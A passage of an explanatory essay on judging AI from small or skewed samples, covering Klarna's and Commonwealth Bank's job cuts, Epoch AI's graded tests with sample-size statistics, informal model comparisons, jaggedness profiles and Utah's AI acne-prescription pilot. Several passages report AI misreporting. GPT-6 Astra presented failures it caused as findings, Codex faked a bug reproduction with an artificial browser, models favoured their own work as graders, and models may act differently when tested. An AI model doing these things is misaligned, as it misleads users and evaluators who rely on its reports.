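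Ranking problems by mentions prevents a company's choice of problems from affecting the count. It works best when only mentions from before the solutions are counted, since a celebrated solution brings new mentions that would move its problem up the list. The 32% is the share that all AI systems and mathematicians resolved between them. It can't be read as any one system's success rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how often their models tried the other 68%.

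### Old models and free ones

An accurate sample can go out of date, and in mathematics this has happened within weeks. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on one line, which would determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. OpenAI's October release included the first proof that confined the zeros to a strip around the line. Someone could reasonably have concluded from it that AI could make progress on the hypothesis but not prove it. djbinder recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove the hypothesis on 20 November, 45 days after the release.

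Most people's samples are much older than that or come from weaker products. In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy described two groups who disagree about AI because they have used different products for different tasks. The first had tried a free chatbot, often the year before, and laughed at its mistakes. The second paid for the newest AI agents and used them for programming and other technical work, where progress had been fastest. Each group's opinion could be consistent with what it had seen.

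The car wash test shows how much the choice of product can matter, even on a single question. Grok-4-1 answered correctly eight times out of ten with reasoning switched on and never without it. GPT-5 was right seven times, while the smaller GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano were always wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero, and its successor, Opus 4.6, scored ten. A user who tried only Opus 4.5 would have judged that model correctly but would have had an outdated view of Claude once Opus 4.6 was released.

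People who get bad results are the most likely to stop trying. Suppose a thousand people each give three tasks to a system that succeeds half the time, and those who see at least two failures give up. About 500 will leave. If they started with no idea how good the system was, they should on average expect it to succeed 35% of the time. When a new version succeeds 90% of the time, the people who stayed will find out, but the 500 who left will still expect 35%. The average opinion therefore lags behind the system, even though nobody reasoned badly.

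News of successes can lead people to overestimate the AI they use. The October results and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from internal models, which are much stronger than the free chatbot on which a reader might try her own problem. Newer models also don't always fix old failures, as the later car wash votes show. A user who gave up on AI after a few bad answers can easily check whether it now does better by running the same tasks several times, along with a few new ones of the same kind, on the system she would use.

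## Companies that replaced staff and then rehired

A company that cuts jobs because of good early results from AI can't correct a misjudgment as easily as a person trying a chatbot. It has to recruit again, and the people who knew how to handle difficult cases may have gone. In 2025, the Swedish payments company Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed such decisions, at least in part.

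### Klarna's 2.3 million conversations

Klarna introduced a customer service chatbot built on OpenAI's technology in early 2024. OpenAI's promotional page *Klarna* lists results from the chatbot's first month. The chatbot handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers were about as satisfied with it as with human agents and resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11. Repeat inquiries fell by 25%. Klarna expected the chatbot to add $40 million to its profit that year.

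Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had an AI-generated version of himself present the company's results, and said he did so to prove that AI could ultimately replace all jobs (Fortune, 2024). He later told Bloomberg that AI could already do every job people do. Klarna stopped hiring, and its workforce shrank from about 5,527 in 2022 to about 2,907 in 2025. Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half* (2025) attributes this to the hiring freeze and voluntary departures, although another trade publication says Klarna also laid people off.

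In May 2025, Siemiatkowski said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality", according to Fortune (2025). Klarna started a pilot with a new type of customer service agent, recruited from students, professionals and entrepreneurs, so it wasn't simply taking back people it had let go. CX Dive reported that one aim was to replace the thousands of outsourced workers Klarna was still using. The company still didn't replace employees who left other roles, and a spokesperson called it "very much still AI-first".

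Klarna also kept the chatbot. Late in 2025, Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to CX Dive (2025). The first month had therefore been a fair guide to how much work the chatbot could take on. Klarna's mistake also can't have come from seeing too few conversations, because its sample contained 2.3 million. But the chatbot handled two-thirds of inquiries in its first month, and its share was the same more than a year later. Its early success on those inquiries was poor evidence that it could take over the remaining third, let alone every other job in the company.

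Klarna's accounts neither confirm nor refute the savings. Klarna (2025) reported spending $53 million on customer service and operations in the third quarter of 2025, up from $44 million a year earlier. Klarna (2026) reported spending $58 million in the second quarter of 2026, up 14% from $51 million a year earlier. Over the same period, the value of the purchases it handled rose 18% and its active customers grew 8%. Customer service and operations therefore cost about 4% less per dollar of purchases, but about 5% more per customer. These costs might have been much higher without the chatbot.

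Klarna's partial return to human service hasn't reversed its wider staff cuts. At the end of 2025, its headcount was 49% lower than three years earlier and its revenue had roughly doubled (Klarna, 2026).

### The Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. It planned to replace 45 of them with a voice bot on its customer inquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank had told the union that AI was already reducing calls to human staff. According to Cyber Daily, it argued that automating simple queries would free staff for complex ones that need "empathy and experience".

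The bank justified the job cuts with a figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week. Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* describes this as a reduction the bot was said to have achieved, while The Market Online says the bank expected it. Staff said their workload was rising, and The Market Online reports that calls increased and that managers arranged overtime and put team leaders back on the phones. The union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal, arguing that the bank hadn't been open about call volumes.

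The bank reversed its decision in August. In a statement published in iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, it said its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the 45 roles were not redundant. It apologised and let the employees choose whether to keep their jobs, move to another role or leave. Information Age describes weeks of pressure from workers before the reversal. Afterwards, the Finance Sector Union was preparing for another hearing on 25 August and asking members for evidence of rising workloads and of jobs lost to AI or offshoring.

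Even if the bot did remove 2,000 calls a week, that seems too few to account for 45 jobs. If each call took ten minutes (an assumed figure), 2,000 calls would be full-time work for about nine people. To keep 45 people busy, each call would have to take about 50 minutes. The bank may have expected the bot to take more calls later, or planned other savings.

The rise in calls doesn't prove that the bot failed, either. Customers may have had other reasons to ring, and staff might have been even busier without the bot. Suppose a call centre gets 50,000 calls a week and the total often varies by 5%, or 2,500 calls. If the bot reduced calls by 2,000, the drop would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. A bank could measure the effect by sending a random share of callers straight to staff and comparing the staff time needed per caller in each group.

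### Why a pilot looks better than the full system

Companies have good reason to automate simple queries first, because mistakes on them usually do less harm. But it makes the early results a sample of the wrong tasks. Take a call centre where 70 of every 100 queries are easy and 30 are hard, with these invented success rates:

| | Easy queries | Hard queries | All queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 90% | 60% | 81% |
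| Bot | 85% | 30% | 68.5% |

In a pilot, the bot resolves 85% of easy queries. The manager concludes that it is better than her staff, who usually resolve 81% of queries, but they would have resolved 90% of the easy ones. If she then gives the bot every query, failures rise from 19 per 100 to between 31 and 32.

This may be part of what happened at Klarna. According to the published results, customers were as satisfied with the chatbot as with people, but the results don't break satisfaction down by type of query. If the chatbot got the easier chats, equal scores would mean it did worse than people would have on the same chats. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a study of customer service in which AI made chats more efficient but substantially lowered customers' ratings.

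An average also gives every query the same weight, so a bot that answers a thousand questions about opening hours and mishandles one report of fraud has a success rate of 99.9%. An experienced agent might notice that a caller asking to raise a transfer limit seems to be following a fraudster's instructions. If she stops the transfer, there may be no loss or complaint to record, so the company's figures won't show what it would lose without her.

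During a pilot, staff can take over when the bot gets stuck, so the manager sees how well the bot and her staff do together. But she has to decide how the bot would do with fewer of them. Once they have gone, she can no longer see how they would have handled the same cases, which makes a wrong decision harder to notice, as with the all-or-nothing adoption described earlier.

Sellers also choose which results to publicize. OpenAI had reason to feature a customer with good results, and it doesn't report on its page how many companies tried similar chatbots and were disappointed. The customer service results on the page are from the first month, and the $40 million was an estimate for the whole year. Klarna was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it also had reason to publicize good results. Siemiatkowski had also promised employees that part of any productivity gains would go into their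 pay, which gave them a reason to report gains.

### How a five-point error changes behaviour

A small misjudgement can change who does the work. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* models a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to AI without checking, or hand it over and check the result. In the paper's example, she succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. She gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure, a difference of 14. The AI is free to use, and doing the task herself takes effort C.

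If she is too poor a checker for checking to be worth her while, she hands the task over when

C > 14 × (0.75 − p̂),

where p̂ is the success rate she believes the AI has. If she correctly believes it is 65%, she hands over any task that would cost her more than 1.4 units of effort. If she believes it is 70%, the threshold falls to 0.7. The AI's true success rate is only 10 points below her own, so an error of 5 points halves the gap.

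Suppose the task takes her 1 unit of effort. If she correctly believes that the AI is right 65% of the time, she does the task herself and succeeds 75% of the time. If she believes that the AI is right 70% of the time, she hands the task over and the success rate drops to 65%. Her 5-point error causes ten more failures per hundred tasks.

Her belief also affects whether she checks. Checking with effort s costs s units and finds a share 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs) of the AI's errors, where α is her skill at checking. When she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. At least a little checking is worthwhile if

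(1 − p̂) × (14 × 0.75 − C) × 2α > 1.

The more reliable she thinks the AI is, the fewer errors she expects to find, so the more skilled she has to be for checking to be worthwhile. The table gives both thresholds. The last column is for a task that would cost her 2.5 units, and shows her skill as the share of errors she would find with full effort.

| Believed success rate of the AI | Hands over without checking if her own effort exceeds | Checks only if she could find at least |
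|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.1 | 24% of errors |
| 65% (correct) | 1.4 | 26% of errors |
| 70% | 0.7 | 29% of errors |

Someone who could find 28% of the errors would therefore do some checking if she knew the true success rate, but none if she believed it was 70%. This change does much less harm than the first one because, close to the threshold, she would check only lightly, raising the success rate from 65% to about 66%. In this model, a worker stops doing a task herself all at once, but once she delegates it, she reduces her checking gradually.

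The problem remains even when workers know the AI's true success rate. Failures hurt the employer more than the worker, and the employer bears only part of the burden of her effort. In the example, the employer is always worse off when a worker hands a task to the AI unchecked than when she does it herself. A worker who needs 2 units of effort for a task hands it over if she knows the true rate but does it herself if she believes the rate is 60%, so her mistake benefits the employer. A better AI can also lead to worse results. If the AI actually improved to 70%, the worker who needs 1 unit of effort would start handing over her tasks, and her success rate would fall from 75% to 70%.

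The paper suggests rewarding workers for checks that the employer can observe. If the reward covers a fifth of the cost of checking, a worker who believes the AI is right 70% of the time will check if she can find at least 25% of its errors. This threshold is slightly lower than the one for a worker with a correct belief and no reward.

The researchers chose these numbers to make the effects visible, so they don't show how common such effects are. They also fitted the model to data on one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician got 17 right alone and 15 with AI, but took about a third less time with AI. The AI alone got 14 right. The clinician's two-case drop with AI could easily be chance.

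The model describes a worker's choice, but the first threshold also applies to a manager. When AI and staff have similar success rates, slightly misjudging either rate can reverse her decision. If she dismisses the staff, she also loses the people who would have checked the AI.

### Was AI the real reason?

The two reversals count as misjudgements of AI only if the companies cut jobs because of what they thought AI could do. The Finance Sector Union rejects the idea that this was the Commonwealth Bank's reason. Its national secretary, Julia Angrisano, accused the bank of moving work to India and trying to "dress up job cuts as innovation", according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*. The union has an interest in saying so, but the mismatch between 2,000 calls and 45 jobs gives its claim some support.

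Siemiatkowski explained that Klarna had given cost too much weight. A company that knowingly accepts worse service to save money may have the wrong priorities without being wrong about AI. His claim that AI could do every job suggests that he also overestimated it, but statements made before a share sale are weak evidence of what an executive privately believed.

Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), by the researcher Mark Ma, describes a study of hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by American public companies over five years. Announcements of AI investment and of job cuts attributed to AI increased together. Some companies laid off staff before they invested, to free up money for AI, so they can't have based those cuts on how AI performed.

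Ma and his colleagues found that share prices hardly moved on average when companies announced such layoffs. Ma takes this as a sign of hidden costs, but investors may simply have expected the cuts. They also analysed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor and found that companies whose employees wrote more positively about AI tended to be more productive. Ma concludes that layoffs make employees hostile to AI and so cancel out its benefits. But employees may also like AI more because it works well at their company.

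The 90% in the article's title comes from a separate study by the Atlanta Federal Reserve, in which about 90% of executives said AI had not yet raised productivity at their companies. The two studies don't show that executives who see no benefit from AI are the ones cutting jobs. Executives may also misjudge AI's effect on productivity, just as the programmers overestimated how much time it saved them.

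### Companies that hold back

A company can also lose money by keeping people on work that AI does well, but this mistake rarely makes the news because companies don't announce what they failed to automate. Reports of reversals are therefore a biased sample, and two of them can't show how often companies regret replacing staff. A competitor that read only about Klarna's reversal and kept human agents on all its customer chats might miss savings like the $60 million Klarna reports.

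Qi and Wang use a mathematical model to compare the effects of overrating and underrating AI. A worker divides her limited time among projects, and each project is more likely to succeed the more effort she puts into it. If she overrates the AI, she takes on too many projects and puts too little effort into each. A larger and better AI can then reduce her total output. If she underrates it, her output still rises as the AI improves, but more slowly. Underrating can even raise the company's profit, because the worker takes on fewer projects, which lowers AI costs. Qi and Wang assume that the company has already adopted AI, so their model doesn't measure the loss to a company that refuses to.

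Surveys suggest that under-use is common, but some come from companies that benefit if managers conclude that their staff need help with technology. Qi and Wang cite a 2026 report by WalkMe, which sells software that helps employees use other software. It found that 54% of workers had bypassed AI tools and done tasks by hand in the previous month, and another 33% hadn't used AI at all. They also cite a survey by GoTo, which sells business communications and IT support software, in which 86% of employees said they weren't using AI tools to their full potential. Doing a task by hand is also sometimes the right choice, as it was for the consultants who solved the Kleding case without AI.

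A company can use AI without replacing its staff. A bot can answer the easy queries, with a random share still going to people, and draft answers to the hard ones for staff to grade before any customer sees them. The grades would show how well the bot handles the cases that a pilot on easy queries leaves out, while the company still employs people who can handle them.

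## Epoch AI's test of models on its own work

A company can test AI systems on its real work instead of relying on a pilot, and grade the results as it would grade an employee's. The research group Epoch AI did this with its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that six recent models all fell short of Epoch's standard for its employees on every task. Graders scored the work against that standard by hand, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Yet the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

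A buyer therefore has conflicting evidence from a small set of tasks that people examined closely and a very large set of questions scored mostly by computer.

### What a score of 65% means

Epoch had run an earlier round in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace, its own Google account and about as much background information as a new employee. It got one attempt at each task, with no human help.

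The score is the share of items on a grading rubric that the work satisfied. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, both at 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that work with this score still fails the task, because Epoch would reject it or send it back if an employee submitted it. The items a model satisfies may also be the easy ones. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

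An average rubric score is therefore very different from a success rate. Suppose each task has 20 items and a model satisfies each one independently (a simplification). A model that satisfies 82% of items will get all 20 right on about 2% of tasks, and at least 19 right on about 10%. A model that satisfies 65% will get at least 19 right on only 0.2%. Tests that count only finished work produce low scores. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of 50 professional tax assignments, an attempt passes if it satisfies 95% of the rubric, and the best model passes 10.8% of the time. In Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compare AI work on whole freelance projects with a paid professional's work. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, while the best agent at the test's release did so on 2.5%.

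Epoch's result also depends on which tasks stayed in the test. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping it makes sense if the aim is to track what AI can't yet do. But the finding that "no model met the standard on any task" then covers only the tasks that remained, so it isn't an estimate of the share of Epoch's work that AI can handle.

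### How many tasks it takes to tell 65% from 82%

Sample size is easiest to work out for tasks that a model either passes or fails. If its success rate is p and it attempts n unrelated tasks, the standard error of the observed rate is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

The standard error is the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one. For a rate of 65%, it is about 14 percentage points with 11 tasks and 5 with 105 tasks.

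Someone comparing two models has to allow for errors in both. She also has to decide how often she is willing to miss a real difference. A common choice is 80% power, which means that if the gap is real, the test will find it statistically significant four times out of five. For success rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the number of tasks each model needs is

[1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

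With 65% and 82%, the top line comes to 3.02 and the bottom line to 0.0289, so she needs about 105 tasks per model. The number rises steeply as the gap narrows:

| True success rates | Tasks needed per model |
|---|---|
| 65% and 95% | 27 |
| 65% and 82% | 105 |
| 65% and 75% | 329 |
| 65% and 70% | 1,377 |

With only 11 pass/fail tasks per model, the same formula gives about a 14% chance of detecting the gap between 65% and 82%.

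This calculation assumes the two models get different tasks. If they get the same ones, as Epoch's did, she can compare them task by task, and tasks that both pass or both fail no longer add noise. Suppose that, of 100 tasks, both models pass 60, only the better model passes 22, only the worse one passes 5, and both fail 13. The rates are still 82% and 65%, but the standard error of the difference falls from 6.1 points to 4.9, so about 71 shared tasks would be enough. Sharing tasks helps more when the models tend to fail the same ones, and doesn't help when their results are unrelated.

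The usual error bars are also unreliable at this scale. In one of the examples from Bowyer and colleagues, a test of tool use with 20 questions, some of the intervals extended beyond 0% or 100%. A model with 19 right answers out of 20 would get an interval from 85% to 105%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Beta update from the first section or the Wilson interval,

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

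where p̂ is the observed rate and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 19 out of 20 this runs from 76% to 99%.

### Why Epoch's scores need a different calculation

None of these formulas applies directly to Epoch's 82% and 65%, because those are average rubric scores. Counting passes instead would give both models a success rate of zero, leaving no gap to test.

For graded scores, the uncertainty depends on how much the difference between the two models' scores varies from task to task. If that difference has a standard deviation of s across n tasks, the standard error of its average is s/√n. With 11 tasks, an average difference of 17 points is statistically significant if s is below about 25 points. Eleven tasks would therefore be plenty if Fable 5.2 beat Astra by 5 to 30 points on nearly every task, but too few if it won some by 60 points and lost others by 40.

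Comparing models on graded scores usually takes fewer tasks than comparing them on pass/fail results, because a score between 0 and 100% can't vary more than a pass/fail result with the same average. If the difference between two models' scores on the same task has a standard deviation (s) of 25 points, about 19 shared tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting a true 17-point gap.

It would be a mistake to treat every rubric item as a separate trial. Suppose 11 tasks have 20 items each, for 220 in all. An agent that misunderstands its instructions will fail many items on the same task at once. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect,

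1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 4.8, and the 220 items carry as much information as about 46 unrelated ones.

### Related tasks and repeated runs

Whole tasks can also be related. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much precision a test loses when its questions come from a few sources. One of the tests consisted of school maths problems made from templates by changing names and numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and recorded how much a small maths model's score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten versions each of ten templates. Confidence intervals that ignored the templates were about as wide in both cases, so in the second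 case the 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

The effect was smaller for real programming tasks. Qiu used public results from 129 AI systems on 500 tasks from 12 software projects. A score based on 40 randomly chosen tasks had a standard deviation of 7.1 points, compared with 9.0 points when all 40 came from two projects. The 40 tasks from two projects were about as precise a test as 26 random ones. A company that tests an AI on 40 tickets from one client may lose more precision than this, because it can't tell from those tickets how much clients differ. Qiu proposes estimating the differences from earlier results. When the programming tasks came from at least two projects, the results of ten other systems predicted the loss of precision for a typical new system to within 3%.

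An AI agent can also succeed at a task on one run and fail it on the next. In Epoch's test of agents on the video game Slay the Spire, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of its runs at the hardest difficulty and GPT-6 Astra won 17%, according to Mantell and Stewart. If each had played once, there would have been about a 66% chance that both lost, and a tester might have concluded that neither could win. Detecting the difference between 20% and 17% with 80% power would take roughly 2,600 runs of each model. At the easiest setting, Astra won 98% of its runs, so one run would usually have given the right impression.

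Repeating a task removes only part of the uncertainty. If a model attempts n tasks k times each, the squared standard error of its average is

(variance between tasks) / n + (variance between runs) / (n × k).

Suppose a model succeeds 65% of the time on average, and its success rate on individual tasks has a standard deviation of 30 points. With 11 tasks and one run each, the standard error of its average score is 14 points. Running each task five times reduces that to about 10 points, and no number of repeats of the same 11 tasks would get it below 9. Using those 55 runs on 55 different tasks would reduce it to 6. Repeats are still useful to a buyer who will give an agent the same job every week, or who has only 11 suitable tasks, and they cost less than writing new tasks and rubrics. Since Epoch's October round allowed one attempt per task, a model's score on any single task could have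 been partly luck.

### A few tasks or thousands of questions?

Large automated tests are good at measuring small differences, but only on the kinds of question they contain. Even a small test can estimate a benchmark score well if its questions are chosen carefully. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) describes a set of 100 questions that estimated models' scores on MMLU, which has more than 100 times as many questions, with an average error under 2 points. For a model that scores 70%, 100 random questions would typically give an error of nearly 4 points. The method uses questions whose results predict the results on others, so its estimates can be inaccurate for a model with an unusual specialism. Its accuracy also doesn't show whether MMLU predicts performance at work.

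That link looks weak in Epoch's results. In October, GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index and tied with it on Epoch's tasks. In November, the newer versions roughly tied on the index but were 17 points apart on the tasks. One reason is that a single number doesn't show where a model is strong or weak. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the index, but Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it trailed by 164 to 167 on the software engineering tests alone.

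But Epoch's tasks don't represent work in general either. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they called it bad at software engineering. A law firm has more reason to look at that test's legal tasks than at Epoch's graphic design tasks.

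How far a buyer should move depends on how well benchmark results usually predict her kind of work. Suppose the index makes her expect no difference, and she thinks real gaps typically stray from what the index predicts by 10 points. She then sees a 17-point gap on a few relevant tasks, with a standard error of 7.5 points. If she weights the two by their precision, she should expect a true gap of

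17 × 10² / (10² + 7.5²),

or about 11 points. If the index had usually been within 3 points for her kind of work, she should expect only about 2. (These figures are invented, apart from the 17 points.) For work like Epoch's, the first assumption seems closer to the truth, so the closely examined tasks should move her more than the tie on the index. For small differences between models, a large test is the only practical evidence.

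The graders' notes may help a manager more than the scores, because she could use them to decide which work to delegate and what to check. Hong found that models reused existing ideas in research tasks, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level in analysing a data centre. The researcher Anson Ho made the case for such tests in an earlier essay for Epoch AI, in which he tried to automate his own job and argued for more subjective grading of realistic tasks. However, another grader might score the same work differently, and people may be strict when they grade their possible replacements. Models would be poor substitutes as graders, since in Hong's study they preferred their own output to better human work.

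If a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, its results may also not carry over to ordinary use, however large the test.

### Informal tests and votes

Many buyers first hear about a new model from people who had early access to it. The newsletter Latent Space put more than 20 billion tokens of text through GPT-6 Astra and placed it in a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers". The same model scored 65% on Epoch's tasks. Both assessments could be right, because Hong and colleagues found that models did best on clearly defined work such as coding. Latent Space's assessment therefore doesn't show that Astra could design a research project.

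Informal testers often choose tasks to find out the most a model can do. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consulting study, asked Fable 5.2 to do the most impressive thing it could, to hack some hardware, to start a profitable business and to carry out original research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Mollick called the model "jagged AGI", meaning that it comes close to artificial general intelligence but unevenly. A few spectacular results are good evidence that a model can produce them, but not of how often it would get an ordinary invoice right.

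Other testers compare models by counting wins. The news site AInauten covered a comparison by Nate Herk in which GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 in 10 of 15 scenarios after 100 hours of testing. If the two models were equally likely to win each scenario, one of them would win at least 10 about 30% of the time. AInauten rightly advised small teams to rerun the tasks with their own data before switching. The software vendor Improvado based its buying advice partly on four everyday tasks. If two models were equally likely to win each task, one of them would win all four in one test out of eight.

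A quick look also misses errors that take work to find. Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, describes asking OpenAI's coding agent Codex which change to a program had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, the agent named a plausible change and produced a convincing video of the feature working before it and failing after it. Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the result. Someone who had stopped at the video would have counted a success. (Codex's next answer was correct, and Luu thought that it had still saved a great deal of time.)

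Long informal use can still reveal things that an index misses. In *AI #197* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra was intelligent but had become less useful in many ways, and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most work. This agrees with Epoch's lower score for Astra, though he wrote two weeks after Epoch published its result and may have known it.

LMArena, the best-known site for preference votes, pools the impressions of many people, who compare answers from two models and pick the one they prefer. About 4,900 votes are enough to detect, with 80% power, that people prefer one model 52% of the time. But the votes measure what people like, and voters may not notice errors. If a worse system seems better because its errors are harder to spot, more votes will only make its lead more certain. Steyvers and colleagues found that people trust longer explanations more but don't judge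 them any better, which suggests that this can happen with real models.

Readers can also misinterpret the error bars on a leaderboard based on votes. Improvado noted that LMArena ranked Fable 5.1 first among agents, but that its error bar overlapped with those of other models. Overlap doesn't prove that two models are equal. Suppose two independent scores each have a margin of 5 points and differ by 8. Their intervals overlap, but the margin for the difference is only about 7, so the gap is statistically significant.

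### Publishing a profile of strengths and weaknesses

A buyer could make better use of all this evidence if she knew where each model was unusually strong or weak. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers publish a profile of these strengths and weaknesses. The researchers work at Google DeepMind but were not stating its official policy.

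A profile would compare a model with people in each of a number of areas. These could be mental abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as writing and coding, or the tasks for which people actually use AI. Morris and colleagues think practical skills would be easiest for users to interpret, but the possible list is very long, with about 14,000 skills in one European catalogue. For area i, the score is

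zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ,

where xᵢ is the model's result, μᵢ is the human average and σᵢ is the human standard deviation. They suggest cutting off scores at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one extreme result doesn't dominate.

In their example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on a mathematics competition where people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, which gives a z-score of 1.99. On a set of visual puzzles it solved 41%, compared with a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points, which gives a z-score of −1.02. A model's unevenness index is the standard deviation of its z-scores across all areas, which is 1.50 for these two scores. A model with the same z-score in every area would have an index of 0.

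The profile can help with the problem of human projection because it shows where a model departs from the human pattern users tend to assume. Someone impressed by Gemini's mathematics could see that she shouldn't expect its visual reasoning to be as good. Morris and colleagues also suggest comparing the published profile with the strengths and weaknesses users perceive. A large mismatch might mean that users need help, or that the benchmarks don't represent users' tasks. A model could also use its own profile to warn a user about a weak area or recommend another model.

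The index is less useful to her than the profile because it doesn't show which areas are weak. It can also be the same for a model that is bad at everything and one that is good at everything. Because of the cut-off, a model 4 standard deviations above people in one area and 12 above them in another would get 3 for both and appear perfectly even. Part of the gap between the mathematics and puzzle scores in the example also reflects who took the tests, since only the mathematics baseline comes from strong competitors.

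A user has to judge whether a model can do a particular task, but even a good profile covers only broad areas. GPT-4 would have looked strong at business analysis in such a profile and still missed the clue in the Kleding interviews. Narrower areas would help, but each would need enough tasks. With 50 pass/fail tasks per area, the standard error of a success rate can be as high as 7 percentage points, so some of the differences between areas would be due to chance.

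Morris and colleagues acknowledge that profiles may confuse users. Stringham and colleagues' experiment gives some reason for concern, since accurate descriptions of a model's weaknesses made participants worse at anticipating failures on some subjects. Morris and colleagues also point out that tools and interfaces change what users experience, so a profile of the whole product may be more relevant than one of the model alone.

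Profiles would need updating with every release. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.47 standard deviations above the human average on the visual puzzles, and its unevenness index on the same two tests was 0.91. A user who still relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro's profile would not give Gemini 3 Pro those puzzles, even though it solves them better than the average person.

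## Loosening supervision after the first hundred prescriptions

Since 5 October 2026, adults in Utah have been able to get a first prescription for acne treatment from an AI system made by the company Nolla Health. The patient answers questions about her health and scans her face with her phone, and the system produces a treatment plan in about 15 minutes. How closely a doctor checks the prescription depends on how many patients came before her. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's description of three stages:

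| Stage | Patients | Doctors' review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | All later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a human | None given |

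Other accounts differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says the second stage covers about the next 500 patients, which would bring the total to about 600.

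### What could stop the pilot

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement between its system and the doctors, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page says that missing a benchmark "stops the advance". Missing a benchmark in the third stage can't stop the pilot, because there is no further stage to move to. But the Office can end any agreement at any time for any reason.

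Utah's agreement with Nolla (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) runs for 12 months, though a change in the law could end it early. It relaxes some state rules for Nolla but doesn't endorse the product, and Nolla can't disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. Federal law may also be a problem, since Utah can't waive it. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

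In an older Utah pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The state's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the pilot in an April 2026 letter, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) reports that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter.

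### What each stage can show

By the rule of three from the first section, 100 cases without a serious error leave a rate of up to about 3% possible, and 500 leave about 0.6%. The chance of seeing no errors at all depends on how rare they are:

| True rate of serious errors | No errors in 100 cases | No errors in 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

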